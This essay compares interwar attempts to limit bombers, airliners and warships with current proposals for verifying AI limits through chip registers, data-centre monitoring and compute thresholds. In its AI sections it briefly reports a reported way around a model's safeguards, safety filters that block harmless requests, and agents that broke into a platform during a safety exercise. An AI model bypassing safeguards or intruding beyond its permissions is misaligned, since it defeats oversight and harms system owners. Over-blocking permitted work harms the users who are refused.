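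Britain proposed registration and inspection of civil aircraft instead of the international ownership that France wanted. Under the proposal, governments could not allow civil aircraft to be built for eventual use in war, or with features that would make military fittings easier to install. This resembled the Washington treaty's ban on preparing merchant ships for guns. Governments would report the weight of every civil aircraft to the League each year, along with the purpose, usual route and home station of the largest ones. League inspectors could examine any civil aircraft at reasonable times, and if they found a breach, the government would have to suspend the aircraft's licence during the investigation. Governments also could not subsidise airlines for military purposes or make them train their crews for war.

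This was far more inspection than any of the naval treaties provided, but the rules had a large gap. They limited military aeroplanes other than troop carriers and flying boats to 3 tons, excluding fuel, crew and weapons, but set no maximum weight for civil aircraft. A three-engined airliner of the time weighed nearly twice as much as the heaviest permitted bomber. An inspector looking for bomb racks would have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger lay in its size and engine power.

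The exception for police bombing was a further weakness. Britain used aircraft against rebels in parts of its empire and wanted to continue. A country with bombers for police work could also use them in a war, so the exception conflicted with abolition. In 1935 a letter-writer in The Spectator was still asking whether Britain insisted on the exception.

### How good a bomber was an airliner?

The German Junkers Ju 52 is the best test, because Germany used it as both an airliner and a bomber. The three-engined version first flew in 1932 and carried about 17 passengers. It would have broken the old Allied rules, since it was around 50 per cent faster than the 1925 limit. Germany's new air force adopted it as a stopgap bomber while better types were in development. Nagamine finds that manufacturers could adapt the Ju 52 and Dornier's large flying boat to military use without special difficulty.

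The table compares the Ju 52 with aircraft designed as bombers and with the Heinkel He 111, which its makers designed as both a bomber and an airliner. The figures are approximate, and the bomb loads are maximums.

| Bomber | Entered service | Top speed (mph) | Bomb load (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handley Page Heyford (Britain) | 1933 | 142 | 3,500 |
| Martin B-10 (United States) | 1934 | 213 | 2,260 |
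| Junkers Ju 52, bomber version | mid-1930s | 170 | 3,300 |
| Heinkel He 111, early version | 1936–37 | 230 | 3,300 |

When the British presented their draft, a bomber based on an airliner could carry as much as a new British heavy bomber and fly faster. The French were right on this point, but the advantage disappeared within a few years. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews found the Ju 52 too slow to survive by day once modern Soviet fighters arrived.

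The French claim that airliners were easy to convert was less convincing. An airliner needed bomb racks, a bombsight, release gear and defensive guns before it could do more than drop a few bombs from a door. The bomber version of the Ju 52 had bomb bays in the fuselage and gun positions above and below it. Most were built as bombers rather than converted from airliners. Crews also had to learn to find and hit a target, though airline pilots already had useful experience of flying at night and in cloud.

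Bombers became easier to tell from airliners as they became more specialised. The He 111, a faster aircraft built for both the civil and military markets, carried only ten passengers, four of them in a smoking compartment in the space intended for bombs. It was uneconomic as an airliner, so an inspector would have had good reason to ask why anyone wanted it.

Engines remained a problem because a buyer could always claim a commercial purpose. Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 Armstrong Siddeley aircraft engines. When the French embassy suggested that such powerful engines might easily be used in bombers, the British government replied curtly.

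Factories mattered more than the airliners already flying. Klemm, which made light sporting aircraft of no use for bombing, built 450 of the 3,284 aircraft in Nagamine's count. Junkers built only 27 aircraft of all kinds in 1932. Yet one of the Nazi government's early programmes called for more than 4,000 aircraft in two years, more than the whole industry had built in the previous thirteen. Germany could plan this because it had kept its designers and skilled workers and still had some modern types in production. The British draft would have put every airliner on a register, but neither it nor the French plan limited the number or size of aircraft factories.

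### Why the talks ended

The Air Commission met for the last time on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain presented its draft, according to Hansard (1936). Hitler had become chancellor at the end of January, and Germany left the conference and the League in October. In February 1934 the British government told Parliament that without an early agreement it would have to reconsider the state of its own forces (Hansard, 1934). When an MP asked in June 1935 about reviving the plan for international airlines and an air police, Eden answered that doing so would serve no useful purpose until there was a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

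Dual use was a real obstacle to abolition because every serious proposal made abolition depend on controlling civil aviation, and nobody produced a system of control that the main powers would accept. French-style ownership required too much of governments and airlines. A single buyer that shared out orders among national factories would also have given manufacturers less reason to build better aircraft. British-style inspection required less, but it could not stop a country from building large, fast airliners and using them in war.

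The airliner problem does not explain why the ceilings failed too. Britain's limit of 500 aeroplanes did not depend on solving it, since a few dozen converted airliners would have made only a modest difference to forces that large. The British draft also limited tanks to 16 tons and new mobile guns to a calibre of 105 millimetres. Heavy artillery had no civilian use, but those limits failed along with the ones on aircraft. The whole conference was stuck on whether Germany would have the same rights as its neighbours. France wanted firm promises of help before it would disarm, while Germany wanted equality whether or not France felt secure. A French plan of November 1932 (League of Nations, 1932) offered to equalise countries' military status gradually but ruled out any rearmament. The British draft gave Germany the same number of troops at home as France, but no aircraft.

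A perfect test for telling bombers from airliners would have removed one reason for refusing abolition. But France would still have refused to give up its air force while neighboring Germany was secretly rearming, and Hitler would still have refused a ceiling of zero.

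## How far military and civilian uses could be told apart in ships, aircraft and AI

Naval attachés could tell battleships from liners by sight, while the Allies used measurements to tell German bombers from airliners. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe have a general theory of why dual use blocks some arms agreements and not others, and from it they predict that governments will fail to limit military AI. The theory explains the case of battleships well, but they also rate military ships and aircraft in general as easy to tell from civilian ones, and many interwar negotiators would have disagreed.

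### Detection and disclosure

An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring also gives a rival information it could use in a war. Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use affects both sides of this trade-off through two separate properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it sets how much monitoring a treaty needs. They judge it by four attributes:

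- physical form, meaning whether the military version looks different
- development path, meaning whether it needs different equipment and production methods
- deployment, meaning whether armed forces keep and use it differently
- speed of conversion, meaning how quickly someone could turn a civilian version into a military one.

Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors can learn beyond what they came to check. Suppose two countries banned armed drones and let inspectors into factories that make civilian ones. The inspectors might learn about weak points that other military drones share, and work out which factories to bomb in a war. They might also take home a company's designs. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn much less about a country's other forces, because nuclear technology has few other uses.

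If a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, a treaty needs inspectors whom no government will let in. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of traits the "dead zone".

### Twenty-nine episodes

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or vehicles for weapons since the industrial revolution. They split some of these into periods because the technology changed, making 29 episodes in total.

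| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | narrow | few obstacles to a treaty | 2 | long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | wide | limits checked from outside or by restricted inspections | 16 | ships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | narrow | limits on a few activities, with intrusive inspections | 6 | nuclear and chemical technology, long-range rockets before 1970 |
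| Hard to tell apart | wide | dead zone | 5 | cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find the Soviet launch sites, but intelligence officers reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and facilities. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

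Other scholars credit the improvement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed it to differences between the rockets themselves. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so this one case cannot show how much each contributed.

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and companies also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration raised both problems the theory describes, saying that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

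The evidence from the dead zone as a whole is thinner. The zone has only five episodes, and one of them, biotechnology since 1953, led to the Biological Weapons Convention, although that treaty has no effective verification. Vaynman and Volpe also had to score technologies whose negotiating history they already knew, which makes it easier to choose scores that fit their argument.

### Ships, class by class

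The study treats all metal ships from 1869 to 2020 as one technology and rates it highly distinguishable. Its appendix gives three reasons. Warships had big guns, armour and powerful engines. Shipyards built them individually but mass-produced merchant ships. Navies used them differently and flew different flags. The appendix does not rate how quickly ships could be converted, although the study's codebook includes this criterion. For a government with fast liners, speed of conversion was probably more important than the other three factors.

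The next table applies all four attributes to the main interwar cases. "Easy" means a foreign observer could readily tell a warship limited by the treaties from whatever they allowed.

| | Physical form | Development path | Deployment | Conversion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | easy | easy | easy | impossible from a civilian ship | high |
| Fleet carrier | easy | easy | easy | no converted liner was a full substitute | high |
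| Convertible auxiliary | hard | hard | hard | about 11 months | low |
| Fast liner | easy | hard | easy | about a week for guns, 4 to 18 months for a flight deck | mixed |
| Merchant shipyard | hard | hard | hard before work began | a few months for a simple carrier | low |

The high rating is right for battleships, which mattered most in 1922. Capital ships made up four-fifths of the tonnage that the Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States in the two classes it capped. The rating is also right for finished carriers, which nobody could mistake for liners.

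A treaty needs a way to tell permitted things from forbidden ones, and the auxiliaries show that telling military from civilian uses does not always provide it. A submarine depot ship belonged to the navy just as a carrier did, so knowing that it was military did not help an observer decide whether it was permitted. In 1930 the negotiators had to separate permitted from forbidden ships within the navy, and a depot ship designed to take a flight deck was permitted until the conversion began.

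The scores for liners are mixed. A liner on a published route was a civilian ship and looked and behaved like one. But Japan's navy had approved the plans of some liners with hangars in mind, and an observer who correctly identified one of these as civilian would still have misjudged what it could become.

The appendix's points about construction and use describe peacetime better than war. Henry Kaiser's yard, for example, mass-produced carriers. Vaynman and Volpe write that, with a few exceptions, navies have not widely used civilian ships in military operations. Their footnotes mention warships disguised as merchant vessels and the British grain ships and tankers that carried aircraft, but not the liners that Britain armed in both world wars. Vaynman and Volpe also list the 1907 Hague convention on converting merchant ships among the agreements about ships. The convention required converted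 ships to carry a warship's outward marks, which suggests that the difference was not always obvious.

The result depends partly on how broadly one defines the technology. Battleships alone might belong in the easiest row of the first table, because they had no civilian use and few military ones. Researchers using the codebook are supposed to check whether a different definition would change the scores.

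Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of inspectors in the naval treaties as strong support for their theory, which predicts that governments will keep foreigners away from a technology as widespread as shipping. The treaties fit that prediction, but perhaps for a different reason, since the negotiators apparently never considered a supervisory body and there is little evidence that they rejected one for fear of espionage. A warship's distinctive appearance also didn't make it easy to measure. Vaynman and Volpe write in their appendix that intelligence agencies could readily check ships against the limits, but foreign observers failed to notice that Japanese cruisers were overweight.

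### Aircraft and the negotiators who distrusted airliners

Vaynman and Volpe also rate military and civilian aircraft as distinguishable throughout the period from 1903 to 2020. They argue that combat aircraft had no civilian equivalent. In the 1930s airlines wanted comfort, safety and efficiency, while air forces wanted speed and agility, and the two kinds of aircraft became more different after the Second World War. They allow exceptions for transports and for light aircraft used against insurgents.

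This is convincing for fighters, even in the 1920s, because an airline had no use for a fast single-seater with machine guns. It is much less convincing for bombers before the mid-1930s. The air officers at Washington and the governments at Geneva treated civil aircraft as potential bombers. The aircraft entry in the appendix omits both episodes, although researchers using the codebook are asked to record ideas that governments raised and rejected. The entry covers the Treaty of Versailles and a series of agreements from 1953 onwards.

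The negotiators may have exaggerated the danger, since an airliner needed new equipment and a trained crew to be an effective bomber. But governments sign treaties based on what they believe, and the question in the codebook is whether people at the time were worried about telling the two uses apart, as they clearly were in 1922 and 1932.

It would be more accurate to score bombers separately before and after the mid-1930s, as Vaynman and Volpe do for rockets before and after about 1970. Earlier bombers were hard to tell from large airliners, and aviation was spreading through both the armed forces and commerce, so they belong in the dead zone or close to it. This correction would strengthen the theory, because both attempts to limit those bombers failed. It would not prove that dual use was the cause, since the Geneva conference also failed to limit heavy artillery.

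Vaynman and Volpe exclude from their sample the engines that bombers and airliners shared, because they consider an engine only a component. They exclude semiconductors for the same reason, which affects what their results can show about AI.

### The prediction about AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of what a system is for would be hidden in its code, so checking compliance with a treaty would require access to its inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI in so many other products that even limited access could expose them. Vaynman and Volpe call these obstacles insurmountable and expect them to remain even once governments better understand what AI can do.

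Their evidence does not support such a strong claim. The sample contains only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes factories, components, support services and technologies that improve other weapons. They describe AI as a technology that enables many others, so their own rules would exclude it. Ten of the twelve excluded technologies they scored quickly, including electricity and semiconductors, would fall in the dead zone. But governments never had much reason to limit electricity, and they may come to have a strong reason to limit AI.

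The prediction also applies only to treaties that treat military AI differently from civilian AI. A cap on the most powerful systems regardless of purpose, like the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence, would not require anyone to tell the two apart. But companies would have to give up products they could otherwise sell, much as German airlines had to give up their largest aircraft in 1922, and inspectors might still learn commercial or military secrets.

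Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), share some of this pessimism. They think AI is more like electricity than like a submarine, and compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing to have "no industrialization". But they think bans on particular uses are possible if governments can define those uses clearly and check one another's compliance.

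They base this partly on the treaties on submarines, aircraft and poison gas made between 1868 and 1938. They think these treaties sometimes failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because governments could not define an aircraft or limit its civilian use. That is a fair account of the rules on bombing, but it does not explain why the powers never agreed to limit the number of military aircraft, because civilian use was a large part of that problem.

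One suggested method is for governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people to ban all small armed drones, whether or not AI controls them. A foreign observer can see a drone's size and payload but not its software. The 1930 naval treaty similarly denied an exemption to any supply ship with torpedo tubes, whatever their intended use. The drone ban would be easier to check than a ban based on software, but broader than the concern behind it, because it would also cover drones that a person steers.

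*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), a more recent analysis by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, puts more weight on politics. It came from a two-day research event run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The team sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

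Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a political choice. In some cases, though, a treaty may simply not need inspectors because outsiders can see what a country is doing, as they could with battleships.

A theory based on technology has more trouble explaining the timing of the decline. Long-range missiles did not become harder to tell from space rockets after the 1990s, yet New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and say they are isolating the effect of technology. Dual use is therefore better treated as one of several obstacles to a treaty on AI than as an insurmountable one.

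### One model with two sets of safeguards

Recent AI products support the view that military and civilian AI will be hard to tell apart. On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with "identical model weights". Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that the company has vetted can use it directly.

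The two versions do not separate civilian from military use, since the vetted users include life scientists and Anthropic also uses Mythos in a product that scans its business customers' software for weaknesses. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same search whether the user means to repair it or break in through it, so a filter can only estimate what the user intends. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters will block some harmless requests. It has also changed what it allows, and Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

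Anthropic released an earlier pair of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same principle in June. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that a less capable model answered when a user asked Fable about a blocked topic, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department put export controls on both models, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

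The government acted because another company, reportedly Amazon, had found what officials described as a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and give it the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The controls barred access by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off its customers' access to both models. The government let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. For more than two weeks, it had treated Fable, the public version, as nearly as sensitive as Mythos, the restricted one.

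The pair scores low on two of the four attributes, physical form and development path, because there is only one set of weights and one training process. Deployment differs, since Anthropic knows which customers have access to Mythos, but a foreign government cannot verify this independently. Conversion is harder to judge. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards when it published the system card, so an ordinary user may find conversion difficult. But the holder of the weights, whom other countries would need to check under a treaty, would only have to run the model without the filters.

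### Looking for an AI equivalent of the 16-inch gun

16-inch guns were unusually easy to limit. They had no civilian buyers, and only a few specialised works could make them. A foreign officer could see them from a distance, and no yard could quickly add them to a ship designed for something else. No AI capability that companies or governments have described so far meets all these conditions.

Software that identifies enemy submarines from underwater sound comes close to being purely military, because few civilian customers would want it. But outsiders cannot see it, and engineers might adapt it from a civilian system for recognising sounds. A navy that cut up a gun no longer had it, whereas a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Owners can also lose control of copies. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta tried to restrict access to its language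 model LLaMA, but someone leaked it onto a public message board.

The ability to help make biological or chemical weapons is more alarming and even harder to separate from civilian uses. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon of this kind. Drug companies would pay for much of the same knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers can try to remove or block the most dangerous parts of this knowledge, but they cannot identify a separate component that is only for making weapons.

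The nearest equivalents are physical objects. A large uncrewed warship with missiles would be about as recognisable as other warships. Small military drones are harder to tell from civilian ones, and Vaynman and Volpe place drones since 2006 in the dead zone because many military models look like commercial ones. A treaty on either would limit the vehicle, but the same software could still run in a command post or an aircraft. Chips and data centres are also visible, but they serve both civilian and military users.

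### Limits on conduct

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what governments do with them instead of what governments possess. Other countries could then watch for the effects of an action instead of having to inspect the system behind it. Vaynman and Volpe admit that nobody could respond to a violation until the damage had happened.

Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how uncrewed naval vessels should behave near other ships. A nearby crew could see whether a vessel kept its distance without knowing how its software worked. But the owner could change that behaviour with an update, so good conduct in peacetime would be weak evidence of conduct in a war.

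The interwar powers had already tried to limit conduct with submarines. The rules they kept in force in 1936 generally required a submarine to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Germany had at first tried to follow similar rules in the First World War, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Britain also used Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships, to lure submarines within range. Vaynman and Volpe note that these disguises contributed to the collapse of those earlier rules. In the Second World War, both Germany and the United States sank merchant ships without warning. Rules on conduct still depended on telling civilian ships from military ones, and submarine crews had to do this at sea, where a mistake could kill them.

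Restraint in bombing broke down for another reason, an accident that led to retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules last longest when both sides can retaliate, neither is likely to break them by accident, and the ban has no exceptions.

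For AI, it is hard to write rules that are both simple and easy to monitor. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be simple, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. Compliance with rules for uncrewed ships would be easier to observe, but those rules would need detailed provisions on distances, warnings and self-defence.

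Observers may also see what a weapon hit without learning what part AI played. Wan and colleagues describe how a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. A *Military Times* investigation found that the likely cause was out-of-date data in the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that the Pentagon uses for targeting. Anyone could confirm that the missile had struck a school, so outsiders could check compliance with a rule against such attacks without access to the software, but checking a rule on how far officers may rely on the software would require records that only the attacking country holds.

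## What could be counted in AI

The air officers at Washington in 1922 found no workable way to limit aircraft, so the powers limited the ships that carried them. Supporters of limits on AI propose something similar. Nobody can see software from outside, but developers train the most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which governments could count. Counting would work best for finding the largest sites. Establishing what a site is doing would be much harder, and most of the tools for checking that do not yet exist in a reliable form.

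### Chips, data centres and training runs

The simplest unit to count is the AI chip, a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI systems need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, uses this unit in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft measures all chips by how many operations they can do per second and expresses the result in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip sold by the American company Nvidia. Like standard displacement, this gives governments a common measure for different designs.

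Governments could count electricity or algorithms instead of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer chips because electricity has too many other uses and stored algorithms take up too little space. Chips are also easier to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they use, and only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

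A government can measure the size of a data centre, the building that houses the chips, by its power supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That would power about 1.35 million H100 chips at 700 watts each, if no power went to cooling or other equipment.

The third possible unit is the training run, the process that sets a model's weights. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, which depends on the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the developer achieves, and how long the run lasts. A compute threshold is a limit on this total. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones without approval. Developers had already trained between 50 and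 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025.

### What outsiders can see

The table shows how easily the institute thinks governments could find data centres of different sizes. The institute calculated the times by assuming that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, half its maximum.

| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
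|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | hard below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | very hard | 2 years | 200 years |

Large data centres need substations and transmission lines, and give off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the work would be visible. A few other industries, such as aluminium smelting, use as much power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that none had secretly become a data centre.

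The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying for a treaty. At the institute's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million. They would use 0.7 megawatts, about as much power as 1,000 American homes. Such a site could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and foreign governments might never find it. The institute thinks that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce, because a hidden site would need to be larger or run for years, but the higher limit would allow far more capable systems.

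Outsiders also have trouble telling what a known data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. Satellites can show the general scale of a rival's chips and power supply, but not whether a data centre is training a model. A naval attaché, by contrast, knew what a yard was building once he saw a battleship's keel on the slip.

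### How governments might check

The draft treaty is the most detailed of the recent proposals. In outline, it would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site. It would give an international technical body a register with the location, type and number of the chips, how they were connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days.
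2. The technical body would monitor chip factories and follow new chips to declared sites. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
3. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would submit its code, data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person, and it could use only training methods on an approved list.
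4. Inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would show how declared chips were being used. If inspectors could not be confident about a site, its owner would have to switch off the chips.
5. Governments would look for undeclared sites through sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

Baker and colleagues examine steps 4 and 5 more closely. They divide the problem into checking that declarations are accurate and the declared work is permitted, and checking for undeclared work at both declared and hidden sites. Someone could cheat by exploiting a gap in any part of this checking.

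Researchers have proposed six largely independent ways to check for violations. Chips could keep secure records of their own work, network devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. With the sensor readings, inspectors could rerun parts of the declared work on trusted computers, then check whether the declared work added up to what the site should have done. The other three methods are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. The last two need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people will talk.

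Inspectors could protect company and state secrets by running tests on a secure computer that gave them only a pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried an early version of this in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect countries could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until engineers make substantial progress.

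Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides trusted. The forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

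The institute's draft treaty cites an estimate that chips governments could monitor remotely would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible in months. Until then, the treaty would rely on inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a precedent. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) studies how the agency's methods might inform checks on AI.

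These forecasts are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher worked on both the draft treaty and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the RAND paper. None of the proposed systems has been tested against a government determined to cheat.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A compute threshold weakens as developers learn to get the same result from fewer operations. The draft treaty cites a historical improvement of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives higher estimates but describes them as broadly consistent with earlier work. The true rate is uncertain, and small differences compound quickly. The table shows how many operations a developer would need for a result that takes 10²⁶ today, if algorithms improved threefold or sixfold a year.

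| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Time until 10²⁴ is enough | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

At either rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would no longer prevent that result by the end of a five-year effort to build verification tools. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, may by itself have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

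Lowering the limit every year would help only for a while. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, governments would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They would soon be monitoring ordinary computers. The institute therefore proposes banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and track where they worked. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the naval treaties had nothing like it.

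Baker and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that any fixed limit on computing can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before similar abilities spread. They also suggest slowing chip production if governments needed more time, though they expect that to be costly.

Carrier tonnage also became a weaker measure as aircraft improved, but naval torpedo bombers took almost twenty years to double their range. That pace is much easier to accommodate in a treaty than the pace in AI, where the number of operations needed for a given result falls by two-thirds or more every year.

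### Smaller models, longer runs and copied weights

Developers and armed forces could also shift to work that a limit on training did not cover. Baker and colleagues point out that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A system that recognised tanks in photographs might fall well below any threshold, much as small, fast warships fell outside the 1930 limits.

Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more computing time for each question. This counts as inference, so a training limit does not cover it. The institute argued in 2025 that using existing models did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer, and was willing to let people keep running them. But finished models can still cause serious harm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into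 the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A cap on future training would not stop anyone from running the models behind those agents.

Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, are even harder to control. The draft treaty would not restrict the use of models released before it took effect, but it would ban further training on them above 10²³ operations. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so a country could make moderate changes to a published model without using a declared site.

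### How quickly a data centre could change its work

Yards needed three to 18 months to turn merchant ships and liners into carriers. A data centre could probably switch from serving customers to training in hours or days, because the chips can do both and the operator mainly has to load different software. A site with 100,000 H100s would then perform more than 10²⁴ operations within about three hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could miss the whole training run.

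Governments could slow the conversion of data centers from inference to training by limiting the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so a site with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models efficiently. To switch, the owner would have to replace the cables, and cameras could record the work. Like the 1922 ban on preparing liners for guns, the limit would stop an owner from doing part of the conversion in advance. It would be less reliable if developers learned to train over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

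Developers usually spend months training a leading model, so if a country broke the limit and others noticed at once, they might still have time to respond before it had a dangerous system. The institute acknowledges that leaving chips in use shortens this time. It estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, but everyone would then lose the benefits of existing AI.

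### Interwar rules applied to AI

The next table matches the main interwar rules with the nearest proposals for AI.

| Interwar rule | Proposal for AI | How well it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Named list of capital ships | register of chip clusters | well for large sites, poorly for small or smuggled clusters |
| Rules for scrapping ships | certified destruction of chips | well for chips, but not for copies of models |
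| Pause in building capital ships | ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | only with monitoring inside data centres |
| Notice before laying a keel | report before a large training run | useful, but hard to check from outside |
| Ban on preparing liners for guns | slow connections between chips | well until training methods change |
| Exemption for small warships | no monitoring of 16 H100s or fewer | worse each year as algorithms improve |
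| Approval of German aircraft designs | approval of training code and methods | well for declared work |

A ban on large training runs is among the hardest AI rules to check, even though it sounds as simple as the pause in building capital ships. This is because a forbidden run could take place in a building that everyone knows about.

The Allied controls on German aircraft are a closer match, because manufacturers needed approval before they built anything. The Allies raised their limits as aviation advanced, whereas limits on training would have to fall as algorithms improved, so developers would face tighter rules every year. Several German aircraft firms responded to the controls by opening factories abroad. AI companies might respond similarly, and they could rent chips in a country outside the treaty without moving staff.

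AI limits would also need faster revision. The powers took eight years to correct the 1922 definition of a carrier. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could reach the same result after eight years with about one 6,600th of the original computing. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. A longer change would need the consent of both the United States and China, and either might refuse if the old limit suited its own developers.

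### The arguments over compute limits

Critics can accept that computing is measurable and still object that it is the wrong thing to measure. H100-equivalents are a workable unit, so the R Street Institute goes too far in claiming that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but the same amount of computing can produce very different systems. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, accept that a limit on operations may not achieve a goal such as preventing harmful abilities. A strict limit would also stop companies from training large models for medicine or business, while still allowing small military ones. Inspections would put secrets at risk, and whoever controlled the monitoring would gain considerable power over the industry. The limit and inspections together might achieve only a few years' delay.

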